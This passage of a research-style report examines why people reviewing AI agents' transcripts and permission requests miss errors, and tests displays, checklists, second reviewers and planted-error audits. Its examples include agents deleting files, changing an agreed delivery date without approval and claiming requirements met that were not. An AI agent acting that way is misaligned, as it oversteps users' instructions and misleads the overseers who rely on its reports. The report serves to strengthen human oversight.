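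Reviewers also seem more likely to miss rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds small mistakes in an agent's work might still miss the one time it deletes a folder.

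The rarity of errors may affect reviewers most when they must approve or reject one item after another. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* suggests that prevalence is less likely to bias people watching a continuous stream, because they don't have to decide whether each part contains a target. By this reasoning, rarity should bias someone answering an agent's permission requests more than someone reading its transcript.

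### Stopping after the first error

Satisfaction of search is the tendency to miss a second target after finding a first. A reviewer who notices that two invoices are missing might send the job back without reading the line showing that the agent deleted the originals.

Researchers measure the effect by comparing how often people find a target when it is alone with how often they find it after finding another one in the same display. They need this comparison because the second target may simply be harder to see. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports two experiments in which finding one target did not make people worse at finding the next, so the effect does not appear in every kind of search. People did miss more targets when they were looking for a broad category than when they knew exactly what the target looked like, and a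 reviewer checking a transcript for anything wrong is looking for a very broad category.

### Trust in the machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* calls omission and commission errors. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem the machine did not point out, and commission errors when they follow its wrong advice. To show that trust in a machine causes these errors, researchers need to give people identical work and change only who supposedly produced it.

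Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. The teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far their marks were from the fair mark on average.

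| Original mark | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI system, rather than a colleague, had given them. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the correction was 0.30 points smaller, which is 22% of the 1.39-point correction to marks labelled as a colleague's. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The label had no statistically significant effect on corrections to lenient marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

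The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be off by 3 points, and teachers correcting a colleague's harsh mark were still off by 1.39 points on average. They seem to have stayed close to whatever mark they were given.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI system. Teachers who thought the grader more able left harsh marks further from the fair mark. But they gave these ratings after marking the work. On average, they also rated the AI system as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI system because they thought it more competent.

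The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper's claim is more cautious, because some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

Change blindness cannot explain the effect of the label. The list of correct answers came with the mark, so the teachers did not have to remember or search for anything.

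### The habit of approving

Coding agents often stop to ask whether they may run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who answer many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

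An approval rate of 97% could mean that people are careless or that nearly all the requests are harmless. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, without seeing any danger in it. A better test is to plant a request that everyone should refuse. For a coding study, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

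The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, though it could also come from testers learning that the requests were always safe. Either way, the drop explains little of the overall result. If the testers had stayed as careful as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, instead of 86%.

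Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. The article does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we cannot tell from the figures whether they failed to recognise the danger or seldom refused anything.

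Developers who review code carefully do not always review an agent's actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the main reason. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

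*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that frequent approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from trust.

### Lack of knowledge and lack of time

A reviewer may look straight at an error and not recognize it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, 31 of which involved requests that gave the user too little information. One request, to run a file called setup.py, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run, and reading the request more closely would not reveal that danger.

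Another 80 of the reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval. These users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Their choice may have been sensible. Checking is worth the time if

p × h × L > t

where p is the chance of an error, h is the chance that the check will catch it, L is the time the error would cost and t is the time the check takes. If 1% of items contain an error that would cost ten hours, and a check catches 70% of them, then a check is worth making if it takes less than 4.2 minutes. For someone who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is worth making only if it takes less than 49 seconds. Poor detection therefore gives people a reason to check less.

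This reasoning goes wrong when people misjudge the numbers. Reviewers who overestimate how well they notice errors will think a glance is enough. Reviewers may also leave out harm to other people, such as a customer whose invoice has gone missing.

### How to tell the causes apart

The table shows what to expect if each cause acts alone. Some entries are based on the experiments above, and others are inferred from how the cause is supposed to work.

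| Cause | Longer session | Rarer errors | "Made by AI" label | Expertise | Warning that there are errors | More distance between inconsistent parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change blindness | No effect | No effect | No effect | Some help | Some help, more if it names the detail | More misses |
| Vigilance decrement | More misses | Faster decline | No effect | Helps if checking becomes automatic | Little help | No effect |
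| Low prevalence | More misses as reviewers learn the rate | More misses | No effect | Little help | Helps if reviewers then expect more errors | No effect |
| Satisfaction of search | No effect | Fewer misses | No effect | Unclear | Helps if it gives the number of errors | No effect |
| Automation bias | More misses if trust grows | More misses, because trust grows | More misses | Little help | Helps if it reduces trust | No effect |
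| Lack of knowledge | No effect | No effect | No effect | Large help | Helps only if it explains the error | No effect |
| Economy of effort | More misses as time runs out | More misses | More misses if the AI seems reliable | Helps by making checks quicker | Helps if checking then seems worthwhile | More misses, because checking takes longer |

The distance column is the most useful one for testing change blindness, but economy of effort also predicts more misses at greater distances. A reader may miss a contradiction with something forty steps back because they have forgotten the earlier step or because they don't want to scroll back to it. Paying people for each error they catch should reduce misses caused by unwillingness to scroll much more than misses caused by forgetting.

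An experiment could separate most of these causes by giving reviewers agent transcripts, some with planted errors. Half the reviewers would believe an AI agent had done the work, and half would believe a person had. Within each group, errors would appear in 5% of the transcripts for some reviewers and 50% for others, and some reviewers would earn a bonus for each error they caught. The researchers would randomly vary how late in the session each error came, how many steps separated it from the part it contradicted, and whether the transcript contained a second error. They would use the transcripts without errors to measure the false-alarm rate.

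The researchers would also record which steps each reviewer opened. Afterwards, they would show the reviewer both halves of each contradiction he or she had missed and ask whether anything was wrong. A reviewer who still saw no problem lacked the knowledge to recognise it. If the reviewer saw the problem at once, had opened both steps and could have earned a bonus, change blindness would be a better explanation.

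Such an experiment would need many people, mainly because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 faulty transcripts in each condition. If each reviewer reads 40 transcripts and 5% contain an error, each gets only two faulty ones, so every condition would need about 175 reviewers.

### Which causes fit the results on AI output

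Low prevalence cannot explain most of the misses in the experiments on AI output, because errors were common in those experiments. A third of the programs that Dissanayake and colleagues gave people had a silent defect, and 4 of the 18 messages that physicians checked (22%) contained an error. In most experiments on low prevalence, prevalence is between 2% and 5%. Errors were even more common in the video experiments.

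The programmers' results fit lack of knowledge and economy of effort better. More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects, and most misses happened without any check that could have exposed the defect. Some programmers may also have trusted the agent too much, but the experiment had no comparison group that was told a person had written the code, so it cannot show how much automation bias contributed. The same limit applies to the physicians and to the person who believed the agent's log about the pizza order.

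Satisfaction of search, in which finding one error makes a reviewer more likely to miss others, is untested because each faulty program or message had only one planted error. If video annotators stopped early, the three-error minimum could be the reason.

Of these results, the low match rate for things that appear or disappear in videos most resembles change blindness, although the scoring may explain part of it. None of these experiments tested the effect of distance.

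The clearest example of people facing a rare error is Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. They missed a larger share of errors than the programmers or the physicians did, but the tasks were too different to show that rarity was the reason. However, the radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the test session, so experiments with frequent errors may well underestimate how many errors people miss in everyday use.

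## Which displays and instructions help reviewers find errors?

Change blindness suggests several ways to help reviewers. A display can put the earlier and later versions of a fact in one place, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember the earlier one. It can also signal when something changes, to replace the transient that a transcript lacks. A display or an instruction can prompt a comparison that the reviewer would not have thought to make. None of these will help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

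### Three ways of showing what an agent did

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists every action along with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts at the hardest task, which was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

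In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

These failure rates include people who saw a problem and accepted it, so the rates of missed errors are lower. One person noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

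The researchers then designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary had citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used these displays to judge finished tasks. They could always open the full transcript too.

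| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People using the list of requirements caught the most wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so they were not just more suspicious. But the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 verdicts out of 23, and differences that small could be due to chance. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer with the list, partly because they went back to the full transcript more often.

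### Why a reasonable process misled people

Many people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows only the gist of the work. If the agent visits the right website and looks for the right price but reads the wrong line, the flowchart looks the same as if it had read the right one.

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right when most runs with wrong answers have one too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 80% of those with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a wrong answer only from 50% to about 46%.

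Showing the agent's process does reveal errors that change the gist. One person correctly rejected an answer because the flowchart lacked a step: the agent had never read the review it needed to check whether the reviewer had children. People also found the list of requirements hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done.

### A combined display

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements to the full transcript. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the highlighted text or screenshot that supported it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

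The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

| Measure | Ordinary display | Combined display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
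| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. People rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

People using the combined display were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted (4.8) than about the ones they caught (4.2). The green ticks may explain this, because they marked requirements as met as well as showing people what to compare. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one.

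The intervals are wide, and the one for time includes no effect. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real benefit. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use.

A display that makes a transcript easier to search doesn't necessarily make its errors easier to notice. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how long a stage took or which files it produced. With a display that separated reasoning, actions and files, people took 90 seconds on average to answer and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing display. But they knew from the questions what to look for, and they also had guidance on where to look.

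Displays that mark failures have a similar limit, since they can't highlight a defect that doesn't cause a failure. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user who opened a branching diagram of an agent's run and found three errors highlighted in red. One was a command that had failed because its argument list was too long.

### Other designs and how well they have been tested

The evidence for most other designs is less direct. Some are based on experiments with photographs, X-rays or radar screens, and a few have not been tested.

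| Design | How it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of error to look for | Prompts the comparison | Tested on AI output |
| Second viewing | Frees attention from the story | Tested in another field (film) |
| Side-by-side views | Reduces the need to remember | Tested on AI output |
| Views that mark differences | Also removes the search | Tested in another field (naval monitoring) |
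| Running table of facts | Keeps old and new values together | Tested in another field (naval monitoring) |
| Separate passes for separate error types | Leaves attention for one kind of comparison | Only inferred |
| Short segments | Leaves less to remember at once | Only inferred |
| Slower playback | Gives more time to see brief errors | Only inferred |
| AI highlighting | Draws the eye to a suspected error | Tested on AI output |
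| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Keeps the AI from steering the search | Tested in another field (X-rays) |

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Unlike the green ticks, a list of questions can prompt comparisons without supplying the answers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested such a list on ten scientists and engineers. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers and then reviewed an AI system's answers. They first pointed out any problems they noticed, then worked through the list, which asked about specific types of error.

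Without the list, only one of the ten scientists had noticed invented citation details, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight noticed them according to the study's table, although its text names only five. The scientists knew these papers well and could easily have checked the citations, but most had not thought to do so. All ten had already noticed places where the AI system misunderstood a paper, so the list could not increase that number.

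The list always came second, so rereading may account for some of the improvement. The list also didn't help with every type of error. One scientist had noticed invented numbers without it, and nobody else found any with it, though there may have been none left to find. The results don't include false alarms.

Specific instructions probably help reviewers more than general warnings. A general warning about conflicting information made no difference to Baker and Anderson's readers, whereas film viewers who knew to watch for a change of actor rarely missed it. An instruction such as "Check that the delivery date stays the same" likewise tells reviewers what to watch for. But a reviewer with a list may overlook whatever is not on it, as people counting passes overlooked the gorilla. A final reading without the list may therefore help, though nobody has tested this on AI output.

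### Looking again

Film viewers found more continuity errors on a second viewing. A second viewing can help because people already know the story, and an experiment on radar screens suggests that playing back something they have not yet seen helps much less. The study in which people watched generated clips twice had no comparison group that watched only once.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes asked 35 people to watch a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. Occasionally the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Someone who leaves an AI agent running and comes back later is in a similar position.

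Each person used one of five displays. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John) gives approximate detection rates for four of them.

| Display | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| Map only | 60% |
| Map with a replay at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| The same replay, with changed aircraft marked | Nearly 80% |
| Map with a table describing each change | 100% |

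The plain replay did not help people detect more changes, and it slowed them down. At the replay's speed, dozens of moving aircraft compete for attention, much as the mud splashes did in photographs. Yet people still used the replay about 30 times in each 15-minute session. St. John and colleagues attribute this to the participants' overconfidence in their own powers of observation.

A fifth display left out the replay and marked each changed aircraft with a red triangle until the person reported the change. People missed few changes with it, but they made more false reports than with any other display. The triangle didn't show what had changed, so people often guessed. A warning in a transcript should therefore give the old and new values, not only signal a change.

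### Putting two views together

When two views are side by side, reviewers have less to remember, but they still have to search for the differences. Rosenholtz compares change blindness to children's spot-the-difference puzzles, where the differences are hard to find even though both pictures are in full view. People have to look back and forth until their eyes land near the right detail. The person who ordered the pizza had the agent's log and its browser side by side but did not compare them.

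Showing an independent source next to an AI system's answer can still help reviewers find errors. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw web search results alongside an answer were better at detecting invented information. They also rated the AI system lower, which gives developers a reason not to show search results.

A reviewer comparing video frames from two shots of the same room might spot differences more easily if the frames alternate in the same position than if they are side by side. In the flicker experiments, people found changes almost at once when no blank came between the two photographs. Alternating would work badly if the camera or the people had moved, because almost everything would flash.

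A view that marks only the differences between two versions saves reviewers from having to search for them. Programmers already use such views to see which lines of code have changed. But a difference is not necessarily an error, and a reviewer still has to know whether the agent had permission to change the line.

### A running table of facts

The table in the naval experiment combined several of these advantages. Each row gave the time, the aircraft and the change, and clicking a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. People detected every change and took 57% less time than with the map alone. In an earlier experiment that Smallman and St. John describe, people using only the map identified 34% of critical changes. Adding a plain list of changes helped, but also adding red circles to the map did not improve results further.

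The perfect score shows only that people can use a complete and accurate table. The computer had listed every significant change correctly, so people just had to copy what it had found. An AI agent's transcript may not yield such a table.

In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) found that a similar table did not help people who were busy with other work. Their 51 students had to classify aircraft, judge how urgent each threat was and fire missiles, as well as notice when an aircraft became hostile. Students with the table missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with the table found the work more demanding and let more hostile aircraft hit their ship. They spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the table, and they looked at a change without noticing it more often than students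 without the table did.

In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to detect the changes. This time the table clearly reduced misses and made the work feel easier, whereas it had hindered students who had three other tasks as well.

This is the best available argument for checking for each type of error in a separate pass. A reviewer might first check that dates, numbers and names stay the same, then check that the agent had permission for each action, and then judge the quality of the result. The argument is indirect, because the two experiments used different people and, in the second, the computer classified the aircraft. Three passes also take more time than one, and nobody has compared them with a single pass of the same total length.

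The contents of the table probably matter too. Vallières and colleagues' table listed about 33 changes in each four-minute session, only eight of which were critical, while St. John and colleagues listed only significant changes.

### Shorter pieces and slower playback

Splitting a transcript into segments should reduce how much a reviewer has to remember at once. Readers studied by Glenberg and colleagues missed fewer contradictions in shorter texts, but the contradictory sentences were always next to each other. Splitting a transcript, however, can put two contradictory statements in different segments.

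A 200-step transcript has 19,900 pairs of steps that a reviewer could compare. Splitting it into ten segments of 20 steps leaves 190 pairs within each segment, or 1,900 altogether. A reviewer who treats each segment as a separate job never makes the other 18,000 comparisons, about 90% of the total. Reviewers therefore need something that carries facts from one segment to the next, such as a running table.

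The best playback speed for video should depend on the error. Slowing a clip gives people more time to see an object that vanishes for a few frames, and annotators have gone through clips frame by frame for that reason. Slowing should not help with gradual drift, because it makes the change even more gradual. Frey and colleagues found that viewers usually noticed the same colour changes when they happened quickly. Reviewers would probably catch drift more easily by jumping between frames that are far apart.

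### When AI points to the errors

AI highlights are a strong signal to reviewers, but they can be wrong or missing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some of which had highlights linking the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights made the students faster but also more inclined to believe an answer was right. This looks like a change in their criterion, much as the green ticks made people more confident.

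Research on breast X-rays has measured the harm more closely. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that may contain cancer. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* explains that a mark draws people's attention to one area, so they may search the others less. In one of its experiments, a misplaced mark also made people more likely to find a cancer and then dismiss it as harmless. The title gives one remedy, telling people that the software makes mistakes.

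Highlighting raises the total number of errors caught only if it marks enough of them. Suppose a reviewer catches a share h of errors without highlighting. With it, they catch a share a of the marked errors and a share b of the unmarked ones, where b is lower than h. Highlighting helps overall if the share of errors it marks is greater than

(h − b) / (a − b)

If a reviewer finds 60% of errors without software marks, but 90% of marked errors and 40% of unmarked ones with them, the software has to mark more than 40% of the errors for the reviewer to find more overall. If it marks 70%, the reviewer finds 75% of all errors, up from 60%, but misses 60% of the unmarked ones instead of 40%. The marks would do more harm than good if the unmarked errors were the most serious.

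Reviewers may reduce this problem by judging the work before they see the marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to look for cancers in X-rays, 10% of which contained one. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, put its mark in the wrong place for 20% and left the other 20% unmarked. Students missed fewer cancers when they gave one verdict before seeing any marks and another afterwards than when the marks were there from the start. The benefit was greatest when the mark was in the wrong place, and false alarms did not rise.

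Some of that benefit may come from looking at every X-ray twice. People may also search less carefully at first if they know that help is coming, as they did in eye-tracking research that Kunar cites. When another experiment made the second step optional, students chose to see the marks on only 34% of the X-rays. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarms were lower, at 17% instead of 30%.

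For an agent's work, judging first could mean writing down the expected result before reading the agent's summary. A reviewer who has noted that the order must arrive by 10 June can compare that date with the one in the summary.

### One changed date in 200 steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to hire 80 chairs for an event on 12 June, and they agree on delivery by 10 June. Much later in the 200-step transcript, after many steps that don't affect the order, the supplier has no free slot on 10 June, so the agent picks the next available one.

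| Step | Plain log |
|---|---|
| 9 | User confirmed: 80 chairs, delivery by 10 June |
| 139 | Opened the supplier's delivery page |
| 140 | Selected next available slot: 14 June, morning |
| 141 | Entered instructions for the loading bay |
| 200 | Order placed and delivery confirmed |

In the full log, 130 other entries separate the two dates, most of them about prices and forms. Step 140 looks like normal progress, because an agent should choose a slot on a delivery page. The last line is true, since the supplier did confirm a delivery.

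A table of commitments puts the two dates in one row.

| Commitment | Agreed at | Agreed value | Current value | Changed at | User approved the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Step 9 | By 10 June | 14 June | Step 140 | No |
| Number of chairs | Step 9 | 80 | 80 | – | – |
| Event date | Step 2 | 12 June | 12 June | – | – |

The reviewer no longer has to remember anything and can see at once that the chairs will arrive two days after the event. Clicking "Step 140" should open that part of the log, because the reviewer may want to know why the agent changed the date.

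The table helps only with the commitments it contains. If the user had also asked for chairs without armrests and the table left that out, a reviewer who trusted the table might be less likely to notice the wrong chairs than one who had only the log. The table could also hide a changed delivery date if its current values came from the agent's summary. The words "delivery confirmed" could leave 10 June in the table, while the supplier's confirmation page would give the real date.

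Nobody has yet tested a table like this on reviewers of agent transcripts. A fair test would compare reviewers who get only the log with reviewers who also get the table. It would include some planted errors that the table lists and some that it omits.

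## How should review be staffed, tested and measured?

Besides giving each reviewer a better display, an organisation can pay for a second reviewer, test its reviewers with planted errors, shorten their sessions or give some of the checking to an AI model. All of these take time or money, so it matters how many more errors each one catches.

### What a second reviewer adds

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed 43 of 71 silent defects, or 61%. If two such programmers checked the same code and their misses were independent, 37% of the defects (0.61 × 0.61) would get past both. A third such reviewer would reduce that to 22%.

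Reviewers' misses are correlated when some errors are hard for everybody. Eleven of 12 people missed the defect in the class schedule, so two people picked at random from the 12 would both miss it 83% of the time. Only three of 12 missed the billing defect, so two people would both miss it 5% of the time. Averaged over all six programs, two people would both miss 39% of the defects, and three people would all miss 27%. A second reviewer would help on average, but very little with the class schedule.

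The overlap can be much larger in other kinds of work. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measures how many times more often three people were all wrong than they would have been if their mistakes were independent. The ratio was 2.7 for both forecasters and people judging emotions in video clips, and 39 for people labelling images. A ratio of 39 is possible only when individual mistakes are rare. If each person is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on about one image in 8,000, so a few confusing images are enough to multiply that rate.

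The same paper reports that people who shared a source of information also shared errors, while people who shared only a method did not. People may not have joined their teams at random, so this is only an association. Still, it suggests that a second reviewer should start from the user's original request and the finished files, not from the agent's summary that the first reviewer read.

### What double reading costs

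Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence on second reviewers, because European programmes usually have two radiologists read each X-ray. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 2018). Neither radiologist knew the other's verdict, and the programme recalled every woman either of them flagged.

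| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |
| False alarms per cancer | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13%. Whether that is a lot depends on how many the first reader missed, which is hard to know. Another 162 cancers were found before the women's next screening. If all of these were already visible on the X-rays, the first reader missed 250 cancers and the second caught only a third of them, which would indicate that both readers miss many of the same cancers. If none were visible, the first reader missed 88 and the second caught 93% of them. The second reader's true catch rate is probably between these two figures.

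Coolen and colleagues also point out that radiologists might read differently without a second reader to back them up. If they would read more carefully, the table overstates the benefit. The extra cancers were also more often low-grade, and some might never have harmed the patient.

A programme in Barcelona settled disagreements between readers by consensus or arbitration instead of recalling every woman whose mammogram they disagreed about. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) found in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* that double reading there detected 11 more cancers and led to 44 more recalls. That is four extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 7.5 in the Dutch programme. Arbitration is a plausible reason for the lower figure, though the programmes also differed in other ways. Each extra cancer cost €16,684 to find, about twice the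 average of €8,287 with a single reader.

A second reader can be useful even when the two readers rarely disagree. The two radiologists in Barcelona agreed on 94.4% of the X-rays, and nearly all the X-rays were normal. But of the 148 cancers the programme found, 31 came from cases on which the radiologists had disagreed.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports use a method called threat image projection to measure how many threats their screeners miss. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether to flag the bag. The display then reveals that the threat was fictional, and the software records a hit or a miss. False alarms are harder to count, because a flagged bag with no projected threat may contain something that deserved a search.

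Planted errors also change how people review, because they make errors more common. The reviewer in the low-prevalence example, who tries to be right as often as possible, misses 95 of the 100 errors in 10,000 items and raises about three false alarms. If managers plant errors in another 900 of those items, the best criterion falls from 2.54 to 1.21. The reviewer then misses 62 of the real errors but raises about 150 false alarms. Real people may adjust less, and the calculation assumes that their sensitivity stays the same.

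A planted error is informative only if it resembles real errors in kind, subtlety and position. The dangerous command Anthropic planted was blatant, so it tested whether people were reading the requests at all. A reviewer who catches every such command could still miss a changed delivery date. To test for such misses, managers would have to plant errors that fit the gist of the work, some of them far from the step they contradict.

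Realistic omissions are especially hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from clinical notes, and 44% of their attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the edited note no longer read naturally. Reviewers who learn to recognise clumsy edits will score well without getting better at their job. Real errors that reviewers missed and someone later found make good test material, though they exclude errors nobody has discovered.

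Managers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find s of the S planted errors and r real ones, the estimated number of real errors is r × S/s. For example, if reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones, the estimate is 15 real errors, of which 6 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 39% to 78%, so the number remaining is very uncertain. If the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, the estimate will be too low.

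### Session length, breaks and feedback

European Union aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. This fits the vigilance experiments, but the right limit may be different for someone reading a transcript, who can stop and reread. An organisation could find its own limit by planting errors at random points in a session and checking when detection starts to fall. For permission requests, the number of requests may matter more than the time, since Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 or more requests.

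Feedback can show reviewers what they overlooked, and the programmers who saw their results did much better in the next round. But when errors are rare, reviewers who get feedback on every item mostly learn that the work was fine, which can make them more reluctant to flag anything. Including planted errors in the feedback should reduce that problem, because reviewers then learn about their misses more often.

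### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately provide a way to estimate the errors that both missed, even if nobody planted any. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found 10 of A's 20 errors, which suggests that B finds about half of all errors. If B's 15 errors are half of the total, there are 30:

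N = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. With counts this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a transcript has 25 easy errors, which each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding, and 25 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 22.5 errors, and the other reviewer also finds about 16 of them. The formula gives a total of about 31 and suggests that two or three remain, but about 21 do. The overlap is large because both reviewers find most of the easy errors, so it doesn't show that they have found most of the errors overall.

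The Barcelona screenings allow a rough check of capture-recapture. The first radiologist found 137 cancers, and Posso and colleagues' figures imply that the second found about 128, with 117 in common. Capture-recapture gives a total of 150, two more than the 148 the programme found. In the next two years, 16 more cancers appeared. Some had probably not been visible earlier, but the study's sensitivity figures imply that it counted about eight as missed.

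Other problems make the estimate too high. If A concentrates on the first half of a transcript and B on the second, they will find few errors in common however thorough they are. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two people seldom make the same one. Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same error, which was difficult even for clips of a few seconds.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how much they missed, and treats the estimate as a minimum when reviewers tend to find the same things. In its made-up example, AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and the overlap between two of them implies that they missed at least 150 good papers. To learn the real number, the organisers have to send some of the 800 rejected papers to human experts. They could expect a random sample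 of 192 to turn up at least 36 good ones.

The same check works for AI output. If inspectors carefully recheck 100 randomly chosen items that reviewers passed and find no errors, the error rate among passed items is probably below 3%. The inspectors need more time or better evidence than the original reviewers had, or they will miss the same errors.

### AI reviewers and omissions

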